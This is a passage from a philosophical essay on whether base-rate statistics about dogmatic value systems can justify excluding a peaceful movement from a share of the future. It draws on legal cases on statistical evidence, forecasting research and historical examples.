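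Respect for the members' autonomy doesn't always count in their favor. If they had resolved to punish outsiders, predicting that they would do so would respect their stated choice. But they have vowed never to bear arms, and the objector disregards that choice because of what other people chose. Wasserman's complaint is most convincing here. It would be weaker against a forecast about a very large population, since predicting that a country of 50 million will have some burglaries next year doesn't deny anyone's freedom.

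Adams's own account doesn't depend on free will. He argues that anyone who puts another person's important interests at risk owes that person security, which means being disposed to avoid wrongfully harming him across a range of circumstances. He borrows the idea from Philip Pettit, who compares goods of this kind to friendship. A fair-weather friend may be good company, but he isn't really a friend, because he would disappear if you became inconvenient. Similarly, a court that relies on bare statistics may happen to reach the right verdict, but it hasn't guarded against harming an innocent defendant.

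A convention gives the Fellowship's members no security in this sense if it would exclude them whatever it learned about them. It could fix this by investigating them, even if it then excluded them. The people who would live near the Fellowship's share could also claim security, and a convention that handed out power without checking the recipients would fail them in much the same way.

### Unequal risks

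The philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil object to profile evidence on different grounds in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (2020). Such evidence links a defendant to a crime through features, such as age or occupation, that are more common among people who commit it. They argue that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on similar charges. Admitting profile evidence raises the risk for innocent people who fit the profile. Witnesses make mistakes too, but Di Bello and O'Neil do not think eyewitness testimony violates this right.

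The earlier example of 100 value systems illustrates the objection. Sixty of the systems caused no mass suffering, and eight of those 60 were dogmatic. A rule that excluded every dogmatic system would wrongly exclude all eight and none of the other 52. If investigators instead examined each system's conduct and wrongly condemned 13 percent of the harmless ones, regardless of type, they would also make about eight mistakes, but a harmless dogmatic system would face the same risk as any other harmless system.

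One reply is that people can leave a dogmatic movement but not an ethnic group. Adult members therefore have some control over their risk, though less than it seems, because sincere believers can't simply decide to stop believing. A more serious difficulty is that other people also face unequal risks. In the example, 80 percent of dogmatic systems caused mass suffering, compared with about 13 percent of the rest. If a convention ignores this difference so that every harmless system faces the same risk of exclusion, people who end up living under dogmatic systems will be in much more danger than people under other systems. Di Bello and O'Neil's principle concerns innocent defendants, and it doesn't show why equality among them should matter more than equality among potential victims.

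Krauss notes in *Statistical Evidence* that Di Bello and O'Neil also make the practical point that even relevant evidence can do harm if the people who hear it give it the wrong weight. Delegates who have just read about Stalin may treat an 80 percent rate as if it were 100 percent. But this risk is a reason to present the figure carefully, or perhaps to keep it from some audiences, and it wouldn't arise with delegates who understood the figure.

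### Blame and protection

Lara Buchak's *Belief, credence, and norms* (2014) connects the puzzle with blame. In her example, you leave your phone in a room with two people you barely know, Jake and Barbara, and return to find that one of them has stolen it. You know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence, or degree of confidence, that Jake did it should therefore be 10/11, or about 0.91. Yet it would be wrong to blame him. Buchak argues that blame requires believing that someone did wrong, and that a statistic like this can justify a high credence without justifying belief. Blame also doesn't vary with credence, so you wouldn't blame Jake at 91 percent strength and Barbara at 9 percent.

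Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, disputes arguments that hold courts to standards for individual thinkers. A jury acts for an institution, so what its members may personally believe need not settle what the institution should do. Buchak's argument is also less relevant in civil cases, because writers disagree about whether civil judgments involve moral blame.

This applies to the Fellowship only if exclusion is a kind of blame, and the objector can say that it isn't. A bank that refuses a loan because of repayment statistics doesn't accuse the applicant of anything, and a convention could likewise announce that the Fellowship's members have done nothing wrong and that it is only protecting other people. The convention would then need a credence high enough to justify the precaution, but it wouldn't need to believe that the Fellowship would cause mass suffering.

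The announcement might not be enough, though. Permanently denying a named group any say in the future looks like a condemnation, and the members' neighbors may well treat them as would-be torturers afterward. If the delegates exclude the Fellowship partly to express disgust at its doctrine, they are blaming its members, whatever they call it. Blaming the members only for what they actually teach would be easier to defend. But teaching a harsh doctrine about outsiders is a much smaller offense than causing mass suffering, and it could hardly justify the same response.

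### What the delegates may conclude

Some philosophers think that moral stakes affect what a person may reasonably conclude, a view known as moral encroachment. Renée Bolinger imagines someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most of the Salvadoreans at a school are janitors. She argues that this person lacks adequate justification for accepting the conclusion, given the harm a mistake would do. When many people rely on the same generalization, their mistakes repeatedly harm the same group.

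Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check, apparently taking him for an attendant. On Basu's view, he could complain about what she believed as well as what she did. Moss's rule of consideration, about keeping possible exceptions in mind, is a related idea.

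These arguments support the Fellowship less clearly than they support Jones or Franklin. The woman could easily have avoided her mistake by asking. The delegates would make a grave mistake if they wrongly excluded the Fellowship, but also if they included it and it went on to cause mass suffering. If higher stakes require more evidence, the delegates need more evidence for "the Fellowship is safe" as well as for "the Fellowship is dangerous." They may not be entitled to either conclusion, but they would still have to decide what to do about the share.

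Bolinger's point about repeated burdens supports the members' case more. If banks, employers and neighbors already treat them as dangerous because of the 80 percent figure, the convention would add a much larger burden. Basu's argument can support them too, because a member who has spent her life keeping a vow of nonviolence might reasonably feel wronged by people who assume she would torture them. It doesn't apply to the text, because nobody can wrong a text by believing something about it.

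### What good behavior would gain

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, defend the courts by pointing to the incentives that verdicts create. If a court will find against a spectator because most of the crowd gatecrashed, he will lose whether or not he pays, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy a ticket. The threat does give him a reason if the court requires evidence that depends on what he did.

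The same reasoning applies to a movement that is deciding whether to reform. Let V be the value of a share to the movement, p the probability that a convention excludes it if it doesn't reform, and q the probability if it does. Then reform gains it:

(p − q) × V

Suppose the movement values the share at 100 and would lose 30 by reforming, through departing members and internal quarrels. If the convention examines each movement's conduct and judges correctly 80 percent of the time, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. The movement then gains 60 from reform, twice what it loses. If the convention excludes every movement of the type, p and q are both 1 and the movement gains nothing from reform. It might even decide that it would do better to seize a share than to ask for one.

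A single value system also couldn't do much to improve its type's record. In the earlier example, 32 of the 40 dogmatic systems caused mass suffering. One more dogmatic system that governed peacefully would lower the rate only from 80 to 78 percent, and lowering it to 50 percent would take 24 such systems. If conventions excluded every dogmatic system from power, none could add to the record, and the rate would stay at 80 percent however much the movements changed.

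However, a movement can sometimes escape exclusion by leaving the type. If the type consists of systems with a text that nobody may revise, the rule gives the Fellowship a strong reason to allow revisions, which might be what the objector wants. But if a new name is enough to leave the type, the rule encourages movements to rename themselves without changing anything else. And if the type depends on ancestry, as it did for people who judged the Mennonites by Münster, the rule gives members no reason to renounce violence, because they can't change where their movement came from.

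Adams objects that explanations like the incentive argument are about the structure of the legal system and leave out the wrong to the defendant. That may be an advantage when the argument is applied to value systems, since it works even if a value system has no rights. *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan, 2021) adds that a legal system could be bad because it encouraged bad behavior, even if it reliably penalized the right people.

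The incentive argument requires movements to know the rule in advance and have time to respond to it. A convention that met once, without warning, could not influence how anyone had behaved. The Fellowship's members have also kept the peace for forty years without any prospect of a share, so they evidently have other reasons for doing so. The argument is strongest where a convention announces its rule early, or where movements expect later decisions about how much they may do.

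### The injustice of ignoring statistics

All the objections so far concern the party that the evidence counts against. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross argues that refusing to rely on bare statistics can be a serious injustice to the people harmed. For example, many workers developed mesothelioma, a painful and often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. According to a theory popular at the time, a single fiber could cause the disease. Nobody could tell which employer that fiber had come from, so every claim would fail under the ordinary rules of proof.

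In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), Britain's highest court made an exception to the usual test of causation and let workers recover damages from an employer who had materially increased their risk of disease. Lord Bingham thought any injustice to the employer was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim." The California case *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* involved women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. They couldn't find out which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share.

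Ross would do something similar in the blue bus case. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 65 percent of the buses, the Red Bus Company runs the rest, and the damages are $1,000. If the court rejects the claim, an injustice of $1,000 remains. If the companies pay in proportion to their shares, the victim gets the full amount. The innocent company pays $350 if a blue bus was responsible, or $650 if a red one was, so less injustice remains either way. This comparison assumes, as Ross thinks the civil standard of proof does, that leaving a victim uncompensated is about as bad as making an innocent company pay the same amount.

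The asbestos employers and the drug companies had all been negligent, but only one of the bus companies had been. Ross replies that if the bus companies have similar safety standards, they expose people to harm in proportion to the number of buses they run. They could also have fitted trackers to their buses, so they share responsibility for the lack of evidence. Either company could reduce its liability by showing that its standards are higher, which gives it an incentive to raise them.

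This last feature also affects the incentive argument. If the base rate only creates a presumption that a movement can rebut, the movement can gain something by reforming, which it couldn't if exclusion were automatic. The Fellowship could open its schools to visitors and let former members speak freely, just as a bus company can install trackers. If it refused without a good reason, it would be partly responsible for the delegates' ignorance.

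In other respects the Fellowship differs from Ross's defendants. They had all been negligent or, in the case of the bus companies, had imposed comparable risks, and a victim already needed compensation. The Fellowship has injured nobody. Ross also thinks it matters that companies can usually bear the cost better than sick workers or injured pedestrians. A convention that excluded 3,000 farmers and teachers would burden a small and weak group, although the people the Fellowship might harm could be weaker still.

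Sridharan (2025) explains in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* that courts also use statistics to decide what caused an illness. In one case, the Texas Supreme Court considered a disease that affects six in 1,000 people who don't take a certain drug. If nine in 1,000 who take the drug get the disease, the drug accounts for only three of those nine cases, and any one patient's illness probably has another cause. If more than 12 in 1,000 get it, the drug accounts for more than half of the cases. The patient must still rule out other plausible causes.

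Such a statistic compares people who took the defendant's own drug with people who didn't, so the court isn't judging one company by what others did. A statistic about value systems could be similar if the earlier movements had followed the Fellowship's own text and similar movements without the text had done much less harm. The objector would then have evidence about what the text leads people to do. An 80 percent rate among dogmatic systems in general is more like the record of other companies' drugs.

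### Is the refusal a reason or a taboo?

People may also reject group statistics because they find the thought of using them offensive, whether or not anyone has a good argument against it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examines "forbidden base rates," statistics that a careful forecaster would use but that deeply offend a moral or religious community.

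In one experiment, 199 American students read about an insurance executive and six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10 percent of the houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1 percent in the other three. Some students also read that the high-risk towns were 85 percent black and the low-risk towns 85 percent white. Others read nothing about race, and another group read that the high-risk towns were mostly white. The researchers had used a questionnaire about race relations to sort the students into racial liberals, moderates and conservatives.

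Liberals who read that the high-risk towns were mostly black gave the most support to charging everyone the same price, averaging 6.6 on a nine-point scale. Moderates who read the same thing were next, at 4.9. Liberals were also the angriest at an executive who refused to insure those towns. They were more likely than the others to say that the company shouldn't use the figures even if they were true, but no more likely to doubt the figures or to claim that equal prices would be more profitable. Conservatives did not become harsher when they learned that the high-risk towns were black.

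In the next experiment, 330 participants set the price of fire insurance themselves. The company's accountants suggested $100 in a low-risk neighborhood, $200 in a medium-risk one and $1,000 in a high-risk one, or $430 if everyone paid the same. Participants chose a price for a homeowner in the high-risk area. Some of them then learned that 70 percent of the people there were black, compared with 10 percent in the low-risk area, and were allowed to change their price. In this group, 27 of the 52 liberals lowered it, as did nine of the 40 moderates and two of the 48 conservatives. Eleven participants raised it, nine of them conservatives.

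Liberals who had unknowingly used the race-linked figures also became more interested in attending black cultural events and a rally for racial equality, and somewhat more willing to help look for a missing student. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as "moral cleansing," an attempt to restore one's sense of being a decent person. The effect was just as strong among people who had already had a chance to correct their price.

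This last result looks more like a taboo than a reasoned objection, since finding a missing student does nothing for a homeowner who paid too much. But the liberals also had a reason to object, because the higher prices would hurt a group that had long suffered from discrimination. People can react emotionally to a real injustice. The researchers warn that the word "taboo" can mislead if it suggests an automatic, unreasoned aversion, because people's limits shift in response to arguments. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a trade-off that first outraged them once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. The reluctance in the blue bus case isn't absolute either. Ross cites a later study in which it largely disappeared when the probability reached 99.9 percent.

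The experiments were about insurance prices in the United States, not verdicts or political exclusion. Still, they suggest that people don't object to group statistics as such. Liberals were much more willing to let prices follow risk when the high-risk towns were mostly white. If the objection depends on a history of discrimination, it could protect the Mennonites, who suffered centuries of persecution, but not a new movement that nobody has mistreated.

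Delegates might find it equally offensive to consider including a system that reminds them of past atrocities. In another of the experiments, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's transplant and spending the money on other needs. Their outrage averaged 3.4 on a seven-point scale when he saved the child after long thought, and 1.5 when he did so at once. A delegate who expected a similar reaction might vote quickly to exclude the Fellowship so that no one could accuse her of thinking about it for too long.

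## Is exclusion a verdict on the past or a forecast?

In the rodeo and bus cases, the court only has to find out what already happened: whether the spectator paid or climbed the fence, and which bus injured the plaintiff. The objector wants to exclude the Ashby Fellowship because of what its members may do with a share of the future. Nobody accuses it of having caused mass suffering. The objection is therefore a forecast, and the courts' reluctance to base verdicts on statistics may not carry over to forecasts.

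Pundik, in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, borrows a distinction from the law professor Richard Uviller. Trace evidence is what a past event leaves behind, such as a fingerprint or a witness's memory. Predictive evidence starts from an established fact about someone, such as a previous conviction, and points to what he is likely to do. The judges in Smith's case called the ownership of the bus conjecture, but a scrape of paint or another witness could in principle have settled the matter. An atrocity that nobody has committed leaves no traces, so any forecast about the Fellowship, favorable or not, has to rely on regularities. Someone who thinks forty peaceful years show that the members are harmless is assuming that people who were peaceful when weak usually stay peaceful when strong.

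A forecast also requires a regularity that extends beyond the cases counted, and the rodeo verdict doesn't. The organizers' count already includes A, so they don't need a theory of why people climb fences. Pundik compares a jar in which nine of the ten balls are blue, where the 90 percent chance of drawing a blue ball follows from the count alone. But the Fellowship isn't one of the systems that the objector counted, so he has to assume that whatever made those systems destructive would also operate in this one. Pundik argues that only a causal connection, direct or through a common cause, justifies such a step, so the objector needs a theory of why dogmatic movements cause suffering. Without that requirement, he thinks, it is hard to rule out meaningless correlations, such as the nearly perfect one between Maine's divorce rate and American margarine consumption.

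### What would the forecast be about?

Schauer objects that the rodeo and prison yard cases leave unclear what the statistic is supposed to be evidence of, since it doesn't point to any particular wrongful act. He then asks how specific an accusation has to be. Suppose four women each accuse John of sexual assault, and each accusation is 80 percent likely to be true. If conviction requires a probability of 90 percent, John is entitled to four acquittals. But if the accusations are independent, the chance that all four are false is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so the chance that he committed at least one assault is 99.84 percent. Schauer thinks it is far from obvious that the law should let him go.

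Schauer then changes the example so that four people each accuse John of a different crime: sexual assault, embezzlement, nonsexual assault and burglary. The arithmetic is the same, but convicting John of "a crime" now seems wrong. If courts could do that, they could punish almost anyone, since most people have probably broken some law. Schauer concludes that an accusation should specify the type of wrong, though perhaps not the particular instance.

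A charge of "tending to cause suffering" fails this test. It could mean a massacre, a famine caused by a foolish farm policy, cruel prisons, or parents who terrify their children with stories about hell. Over a long enough period, it would be true of nearly every value system. Suppose a fairly benign system has a 2 percent chance of causing mass suffering in any decade, independently of other decades. It then has about an 18 percent chance of doing so at least once in a century and an 87 percent chance in a thousand years, which is more than the 80 percent that the objector holds against the Fellowship. If the charge covers the whole long-term future, it also applies to the objector's own value system.

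So he has to say what kind of harm he expects, who would suffer it, how much power the Fellowship would need to cause it and how soon it would happen. Then he has to recount his cases for that kind of harm. If 12 of the 32 destructive dogmatic systems in the earlier example committed massacres and the other 20 caused famines or ran cruel prisons, the rate for massacres is 12 in 40, or 30 percent, not 80.

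But he doesn't have to predict a particular atrocity. Schauer points out that the law already recognizes wrongs that consist of many acts, such as creating a hostile workplace or running a criminal organization. Persecution is a wrong of this kind. He could predict "deliberate persecution of outsiders, on a large scale, within a century of gaining control of a territory," which specifies a type of harm and a period, and historians could later check whether it had happened.

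### Institutions that predict

Institutions that have to make predictions routinely use base rates. A life insurer charges a sixty-year-old smoker more because of what happened to other smokers, without needing to know anything about his lungs. Parole boards have used similar methods for about a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole. He scored each man on 21 factors, including his offense, his work record and his father's nationality. Of the men with the most favorable scores, 1.5 percent violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with the least favorable.

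Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, explains why statistics seem to fit predictive decisions. A bail hearing requires proof only of an elevated risk that the accused will flee, so the probability is part of the claim itself. Chiao cites the philosopher Susan Haack, who distinguishes "S will probably do X" from "probably, S did X," where "probably" only expresses uncertainty about what S did. Chiao adds that a judge who considers the accused's drug use, unemployment and demeanor is also generalizing from other people. Researchers can test a statistical tool's generalizations, but the judge's depend on her own experience.

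Pundik raises a related difficulty for the view that base rates are defective evidence. If an inference is too defective to convict someone, why is it good enough to predict what he will do? A defender of sensitivity or normic support could reasonably answer that a verdict needs more than a probability and a forecast doesn't. But this concedes most of the objector's point, because a base rate's lack of sensitivity or normic support is then no reason to ignore it when making a forecast.

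Even in prediction, people don't accept every use of base rates. In 2011 the European Union's highest court ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, although the sexes differ in life expectancy and how often they crash their cars. Insurance and parole decisions are also less drastic than exclusion. A driver with a bad record usually pays more instead of losing the right to insurance forever, and a prisoner denied parole can often apply again.

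### Formulas and experts

The delegates might hope to avoid base rates by consulting experts on the Fellowship, such as an anthropologist who has lived on one of its farms. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behavior with predictions from a formula or table. The mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

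Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments?* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgments about offenders, found that risk assessment tools predicted reoffending better than unstructured judgment did. The result held across different populations and settings, and when the researchers allowed for bias in the studies.

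Tools that predict violence better than experts can still be wrong often. A summary of research from Palo Alto University reports that only 41 percent of the people whom tools rated as high risk for violence later committed violent offenses, while the low-risk ratings were right 91 percent of the time. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* warns against exaggerating how much forecasting has improved, and notes that a high rate of false alarms did much to discredit psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s. If a convention used a tool this accurate to exclude every system rated high risk, most of its exclusions would be mistaken.

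These studies also give less support to the objector's method than they may seem to. The formulas usually include a person's previous offenses, his age and other facts about him, and combine them by a fixed rule. The studies show that a fixed rule generally combines such facts at least as well as an expert does, not that anyone should leave out most of the facts and look up the rate for a single group. A tool built on these lines would give some weight to the Fellowship's forty peaceful years and its vow never to bear arms. That weight might be small if earlier peaceful movements had usually become violent once they gained power, but someone would have to check whether they had.

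Psychologists who study forecasting recommend a similar combination. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo call estimating from the plans and circumstances of the case itself the inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out, and can then adjust the figure if there is good reason to think that this case is different.

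The Fellowship's representatives would probably take the inside view. They know their friends, can't imagine any of them torturing a neighbor, and may sincerely promise to govern gently. Many movements must have felt the same before they had power. The outside view helps correct this confidence, even when people disagree about which cases are similar, as they do with the Fellowship.

### Few cases and little feedback

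The case for statistical prediction comes from settings where there are many similar cases and forecasters can usually find out whether they were right. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* compares actuarial tools with insurance, because both rely on the strength of a correlation without trying to explain it. They can do this because new cases keep arriving. If smokers started to live longer than everyone else, insurers would notice within a few years and change their prices. So Pundik's demand for a causal connection matters less to an insurer, who can discover a spurious correlation by losing money. The objector has perhaps forty cases, many related to one another, and no new ones to test his rule on.

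The same problem affects Chiao's defense of statistical evidence. He proposes judging a method by how well it tracks the truth over the long run, as doctors judge a medical test by its rates of false positives and false negatives. But a convention that makes a few dozen decisions once has no long run over which to judge its method.

Mistakes in permanent exclusion would also go undetected, because nobody learns what a person would have done outside if he never gets out. New York had this problem until 1966. The state had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to the same review as other people facing commitment. New York then moved 967 patients like him to ordinary mental hospitals. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza found that roughly a fifth of the patients they followed assaulted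 someone over about four years, and that fewer than 3 percent of the whole group returned to a secure hospital. Without the ruling, the state could have gone on believing that nearly all of them were too dangerous to move.

Forecasts also get worse as they reach further ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that in Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics declined toward chance about five years out. Some things change slowly enough to allow longer forecasts. In a later study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and others found that specialists did better than nonspecialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. The Fellowship's text changes more slowly than most things in politics, which may help the objector. But 25 years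 is very short compared with the period a division of the long-term future would cover.

None of this makes experts' judgment of individual cases more reliable, because they get no more feedback than the statistician does. The lack of feedback is a reason to be less confident in any forecast about the Fellowship, including the forecast that it would be harmless.

### Predicted choices

Some people object to penalizing anyone for a choice he hasn't made, however good the forecast. Pundik's example of Richard shows when this objection applies. Richard has been exposed to radiation that gives everyone exposed to it blotchy skin and an irresistible urge to attack people. A hospital that sees the blotches may restrain him. But Pundik thinks a court that used them to convict him of an earlier attack would contradict itself, because it would treat his violence as both free and caused by the radiation.

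If excluding the Fellowship is like restraining Richard, Pundik's account doesn't rule it out. But the comparison also implies limits on how the exclusion is done. A decent hospital would restrain Richard only while the urge lasted and would keep checking whether he had recovered. It would make him as comfortable as possible and would not treat him as a criminal.

Pundik suggests, more radically, that a free action, in the sense that blame requires, has no probability at all. Suppose a man outside a bank is torn between robbing it and walking away. If his choice is free, then on this view even someone who knew everything about him could not put odds on it. People can predict that a colleague will drink coffee tomorrow morning, but only because that action isn't free in the relevant sense. If Pundik is right, the delegates can't use the 80 percent figure to predict what the Fellowship's members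 would freely choose, only what habit, fear or indoctrination would make them do.

Most philosophers of free will disagree, because they think an action can be both free and fairly predictable. Even if Pundik is right, potential victims would have little reason to care whether the members persecuted them freely or because they were indoctrinated. So his view would be a reason not to blame the members in advance, but hardly a reason not to protect other people from them.

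Another complaint is that exclusion would heavily burden people who have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that the police can make predictions from crime statistics and still treat people as individuals, as long as people can anticipate which facts about them will count and can act to avoid them. She also condemns using unchosen traits as evidence of lawbreaking. Burgess's table fails this test because it uses the nationality of a prisoner's father, which no prisoner chose. A rule against anyone born into the Fellowship would also fail, but a rule against movements that teach their members to punish outsiders could pass if the convention announced it early.

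### A future unlike the past

The objector's figure also comes from a world with particular technologies and shortages, and advanced technology could make it too low or too high.

A forecast of harm based on the past could be too low because people with cruel intentions have often failed to carry them out. In October 1943 the German occupiers of Denmark set out to deport the country's Jews. A German official leaked the plan, and Danes helped more than 7,000 people escape to Sweden by boat. A regime with much better surveillance might have caught them, and one with automated police would not have had to worry about officials leaking its plans. The fanaticism essay gives this as one reason to expect people's ultimate wants to matter more as their control over the world grows.

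It could be too high because many atrocities had less to do with what anyone wanted for its own sake. In Eswaran's model, groups commit atrocities partly to gain territory. Others have killed because they feared their enemies would attack first. People with plenty of land and energy, and reliable protection against attack, would have fewer such motives. But new weapons might make people more afraid, and some things, such as a holy city, would stay scarce however rich everyone became.

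A hypothetical split of the 40 dogmatic systems shows how these changes could interact. Suppose 20 of them aimed to make outsiders suffer. Sixteen succeeded, and somebody stopped the other four. The remaining 20 had no such aim, but 16 of them still caused mass suffering, through wars over land or fear of invasion. Suppose also that all 20 cruel systems would succeed in a world without serious obstacles, and that only two of the others would cause mass suffering in a world with little scarcity or fear.

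| Conditions | Destructive systems among the 20 that aimed at suffering | Destructive systems among the 20 that did not | Rate for all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 16 | 16 | 80% |
| Fewer obstacles | 20 | 16 | 90% |
| Less scarcity and fear | 16 | 2 | 45% |
| Both changes | 20 | 2 | 55% |

The rate for the type could end up above or below a threshold of one half, but the difference between groups within the type matters more. In the past, systems that aimed at suffering and those that didn't were both destructive 80 percent of the time, so a historian would have found that a system's aims made no difference. With both changes, the rate is 100 percent for the systems that aimed at suffering and 10 percent for the others. The delegates could then learn very little about the Fellowship from the average for dogmatic systems unless they knew what its members wanted.

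A value system can also be dangerous without having caused harm in the past. The deep ecologists in Tomasik's example have no record of causing mass suffering in power. But if they could settle other planets and fill them with wild ecosystems, animal welfarists would regard the result as suffering on an unprecedented scale. A rule based only on historical frequencies would not exclude the deep ecologists.

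### What is left of the courts' reluctance

If exclusion is a forecast, Thomson's demand for a causal link doesn't apply, since no forecast could meet it. The objection that a base rate doesn't provide knowledge is also much weaker, because insurers and parole boards make sensible decisions without knowing what any one person will do. And if exclusion really is a precaution, objections to blaming people on statistical grounds don't apply either.

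Other parts of a court's reluctance still apply to delegates. They have at least as much reason as a court to insist on a specific type of harm, because nearly any system will eventually cause some kind of suffering. They have more reason than a court to ask what produced the statistic. The bus company's 80 percent share describes the street on the night of the accident, whatever the reason for that share, while the rate for dogmatic systems is useful only if its causes will still operate under very different conditions.

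The argument from incentives also still applies, and may be stronger. Chiao doubts that relying on statistics in court weakens deterrence much, because many people never expect a lawsuit and most have moral reasons to obey the law anyway. He allows that the effect may differ for parties with regular legal advice. A movement negotiating for a share of the future would be such a party, and would presumably study the rules closely. It would also still have time to change, unlike a spectator on trial, who can no longer buy a ticket.

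Finally, a forecast can depend on what the forecaster decides. The delegates' terms could change what the Fellowship does, whereas no verdict changes whether A paid at the gate. A probability of 0.8 for a dogmatic system with an army and no neighbors to restrain it doesn't apply to 3,000 people who receive a valley, open their schools to inspectors and have no army. The objector's statistic comes from the systems that ruled, mostly without such terms, so the delegates can't use it to estimate how much difference the terms would make.

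## What would individualized evidence about a value system be?

The delegates know how other dogmatic systems turned out, but they have to predict what the Ashby Fellowship's members would do with a valley and a set of terms. Tribe would want individualized evidence about that. In a bus case, a passenger who read the name on the side could provide it. A value system is harder to observe, because its commitments have effects only when people act on them. Investigators can read its doctrine, find out what its adherents have done in its name, study any place where they have ruled, and see how they respond to criticism and whether they keep agreements. Nobody seems to have published such a list for deciding who may share in the future, but judges assessing political parties have used much of the same evidence.

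### Doctrine, conduct, power and promises

Doctrine is usually the first evidence available, because people write down their aims long before they can carry them out. Commands are more informative than beliefs, as Silva's account of goals would suggest. The Fellowship's text doesn't command members to hurt outsiders.

A text can mislead investigators about what people do, even when it gives a plain command or sounds benign. Deuteronomy says that parents must bring a stubborn and rebellious son to the elders and that the men of the town must stone him, but some rabbis in the Talmud read the conditions so strictly that, in their view, no such case had ever occurred or ever would. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly, but in 1937 and 1938 the secret police shot nearly 700,000 people. So investigators would probably learn more from what the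 Fellowship's teachers tell children to do about outsiders than from the text alone.

Adherents' past conduct shows how they understand their doctrine. A weak movement may be peaceful only because it has few opportunities for violence, but it always has some. In forty years the Fellowship's members could have beaten up a neighbor, burned a barn or hunted down someone who left. They never did, so they probably have no general urge to hurt outsiders. Their record is much weaker evidence about whether they would pass cruel laws, because they have never been able to pass any. In a movement of a hundred million adherents, by contrast, a few will commit murder and cite the doctrine as their reason, and their crimes may reveal little about the rest.

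How a movement behaves in power is the most direct evidence, and it can differ sharply between movements that looked alike when they were weak. English Puritans complained of persecution in the early seventeenth century, and many of them emigrated. In Massachusetts, where they made the laws, they banished dissenters and hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661. The English authorities had also persecuted Quakers, but when the Quaker William Penn founded Pennsylvania in 1681, he let people of other faiths worship there. An observer who knew only that both groups had suffered and wanted to be left alone could not have predicted this difference. Their doctrines would have been a better guide, since Quakers objected to religious compulsion in general, while most Puritans objected mainly to being compelled themselves.

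A movement founded last year has no record in power, and the Fellowship has never ruled outsiders. But the Fellowship's members have power over their own children and over dissenters among them. If teachers beat pupils for asking questions, or families cut off relatives who leave, the delegates would have some evidence of how the members treat people who can't resist.

A division of the future is an agreement, so the delegates would also want to know whether the members keep their word. In January 1934 Germany and Poland signed a ten-year declaration of nonaggression. Hitler observed it for five years while he rearmed, renounced it in April 1939 and invaded in September. His early compliance was weak evidence that he would keep his word, because he wasn't yet ready to fight. A kept promise is better evidence when breaking it would have benefited whoever made it. Suppose the Fellowship once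 bought a field and verbally promised the seller to keep a footpath open. He died the next year, and the members have kept the path open for twenty years, although nobody could have made them and it takes up good land.

Honest people can still be impervious to argument, so how a group responds to criticism is a separate test. The rule against revising the text counts against the Fellowship, but it matters more how the Fellowship treats a member who says at a meeting that the passage about outsiders is wrong. If she can go on teaching in the school afterward, the members have at least some way to notice their mistakes.

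All of this evidence becomes easier to fake once a movement knows somebody is judging it. Rewarding good conduct gives a movement a reason to reform, as the incentive argument holds, but also a reason to look reformed until it has its share. Evidence is therefore stronger if it dates from before anyone expected a convention, or if it is hard to fake. A movement can publish a gentle statement of principles in an afternoon, but hardly anyone would raise two generations of children on nonviolence as a trick, partly because the children might sincerely adopt it.

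### Communists before the U.S. Supreme Court

The Smith Act made it a crime to belong to an organization that advocated the violent overthrow of the government, if the member knew its purpose. In prosecutions under the act, American judges had to separate a doctrine from what people did with it. The Supreme Court decided two such appeals on June 5, 1961, both concerning the Communist Party.

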